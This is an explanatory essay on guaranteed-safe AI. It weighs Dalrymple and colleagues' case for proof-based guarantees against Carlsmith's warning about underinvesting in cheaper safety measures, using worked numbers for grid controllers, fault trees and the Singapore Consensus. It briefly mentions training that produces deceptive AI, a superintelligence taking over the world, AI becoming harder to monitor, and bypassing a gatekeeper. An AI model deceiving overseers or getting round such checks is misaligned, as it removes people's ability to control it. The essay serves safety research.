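In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues start from the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. They argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, so developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their systems' safety. They do not think tests alone can provide this evidence, so they expect guarantees based on a world model to become a necessity, rather than one method among many, for the more dangerous systems.

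They place the boundary at the third of Anthropic's *AI Safety Levels*, which classify models by the danger they pose. In the version they cite, this level covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. Today's frontier agents clearly meet the second condition, and developers have released them without guarantees.

The argument is about how much confidence the evidence can justify, so the absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute it. A system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. The 2026 findings support the claim that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

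Even if tests are insufficient, a guarantee of this kind may not be the only adequate alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability might also lead to quantitative guarantees. The industries they take as examples combine calculations, tests, redundant parts and experience from earlier accidents, rather than formally proving that a whole aircraft or power plant is safe. Engineers in those industries also know far more about their machines than anyone knows about a frontier model.

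If high-stakes AI requires a guarantee and nobody can produce one, the logical conclusion is to hold the AI back, which takes an agreement or a law as well as research. For general-purpose models, the argument for requiring guarantees therefore supports restraining capabilities more strongly than it supports any particular research programme. It supports both for narrow systems such as grid controllers, where useful bounds may be achievable.

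### The cost of aiming too high

Carlsmith asks where additional effort would do the most good. How hard it is to make advanced AI safe depends partly on technical facts that nobody controls, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce deceptive systems. People can only widen the range of situations they would handle well. Carlsmith distinguishes this from trying to be safe whatever the technical facts turn out to be. He warns that if people focus too much on making AI "provably safe", they may underinvest in less ambitious improvements that are easier to achieve.

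In his second example, which is political, a breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a hostile superintelligence that can easily take over the world. Protecting people even in that case might require a highly coercive world government, which would bring many dangers of its own.

Whether guarantees should take priority depends on how hard the technical problem is likely to be. Suppose a package of cheap improvements raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the problem is moderate and by one point if it is hard. Spending the same money on guarantees raises it by two points in the moderate case and 15 in the hard case. These numbers are invented, but they represent the view that proofs matter most when AI systems are hard to trust.

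If the chance that the problem is hard is 20%, the cheap improvements add 8.2 points on average and guarantees add 4.6. At 50%, the cheap improvements add 5.5 and guarantees add 8.5. The two are equal at about 36%. If the work on guarantees has only a 50% chance of succeeding in time, its expected benefit halves, and it is the better choice only if the chance of a hard problem exceeds about 58%.

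So the warning is sound, but it leaves open how much effort would be too much. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and criticises plans that offer no hope in that case. The choice is also less stark in practice than in the example, because people can divide the money. The first specialists in a neglected field may achieve more than the next hundred in a crowded one, and researchers in formal methods may not be equally good at red-teaming.

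His objection to preparing for every worst case applies to some parts of guaranteed safe AI much more than to others. Engineers design the gatekeeper on the assumption that the AI searching for a proof has the worst possible motives, which adds little work because a small program can check the proof. But each additional possibility they include in the world model, such as unusual behavior by pedestrians or households or extreme weather, makes the certified system less useful. Engineers can therefore distrust the AI almost everywhere while limiting how many worst cases they include in the world model.

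Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers must repeat a thorough evaluation for every new system, while much of the cost of specifications and verification tools is a one-off. Suppose an evaluation costs £2 million per system, and a verification programme costs £50 million to set up and £500,000 for each system after that. Verification becomes cheaper in total from the 34th system. Such savings are plausible for a series of similar grid controllers, but much less so for frontier models, because new abilities create new ways to cause harm, and people would have to revise the world model and the specification each time.

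The two sides agree more than their strongest statements suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio that provides the best protection available whenever dangerous capabilities arrive, and they include tests that take few resources. Carlsmith wants work on many milestones at once. They differ more on what a developer may do without a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think the developer of a sufficiently dangerous system should have to show that it is safe. Carlsmith also values restraint, but he allows that proceeding on imperfect evidence may sometimes be the better risk to take.

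### Proved parts in a wider safety case

Engineers can use proofs where proofs are strong, without waiting for a guarantee that covers everything. Dalrymple and colleagues expect quick partial successes, such as verified sensors, remote off switches and *geofencing*, which keeps a machine inside a permitted area. Each can provide one premise of a safety case.

Suppose the safety case for an AI that controls an electricity grid identifies three ways in which it could cause a serious blackout within a year:

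- The controller fails even though every assumption holds. A proof limits the probability to 0.0001.
- The world model omits something important. Experts estimate a probability of at most 0.002.
- Someone bypasses the gatekeeper. Security specialists estimate at most 0.001.

If the list is complete and the estimates are right, the total risk is at most 0.0031. A proof ten times as strong would lower this by only about 3%, while halving the risk from the world model would lower it by about a third. But without the proof, engineers might have to rely on tests that show only that the failure rate is below 0.05, and that one item would make up most of the total. This fits Carlsmith's point about marginal effort. The first proof is very valuable, but once it has reduced the risk it covers, further effort should usually go elsewhere.

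Proofs can also support claims about redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues describe *fault trees*, which engineers use to calculate how failures of individual parts combine. If two alarms each miss one danger in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same danger only once in 10,000. But if a single fault also disables both alarms in one case out of 500, they both miss about 21 dangers in 10,000, almost all because of the shared fault.

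A verified barrier like the one in the HACMS helicopter could prevent an attacker who controls one alarm's software from using it to change the other's. This would remove one shared cause of failure, but it would not help if both alarms contain networks trained on the same faulty data. The safety case would need separate evidence about that risk.

The *Singapore Consensus* gives guarantees a similar place. It came out of an April 2025 conference whose more than 100 participants, from 11 countries, included Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It follows the principle of *defence in depth*, using several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause a disaster. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

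The document lists "guaranteed safety by design" as one of six topics on how to build systems, along with others such as robustness and honesty. It mentions programs extracted from trained networks, world models with formal guarantees, and large systems assembled from verified components. It also lists quantitative and formal verification among the ways to check a finished system. The document does not rank these topics, so it supports funding the agenda but not prioritizing it over the others.

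Tegmark and colleagues write that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further research may change this. In the meantime, they suggest guarantees for individual modules, which would leave people with fewer parts of the system to control actively.
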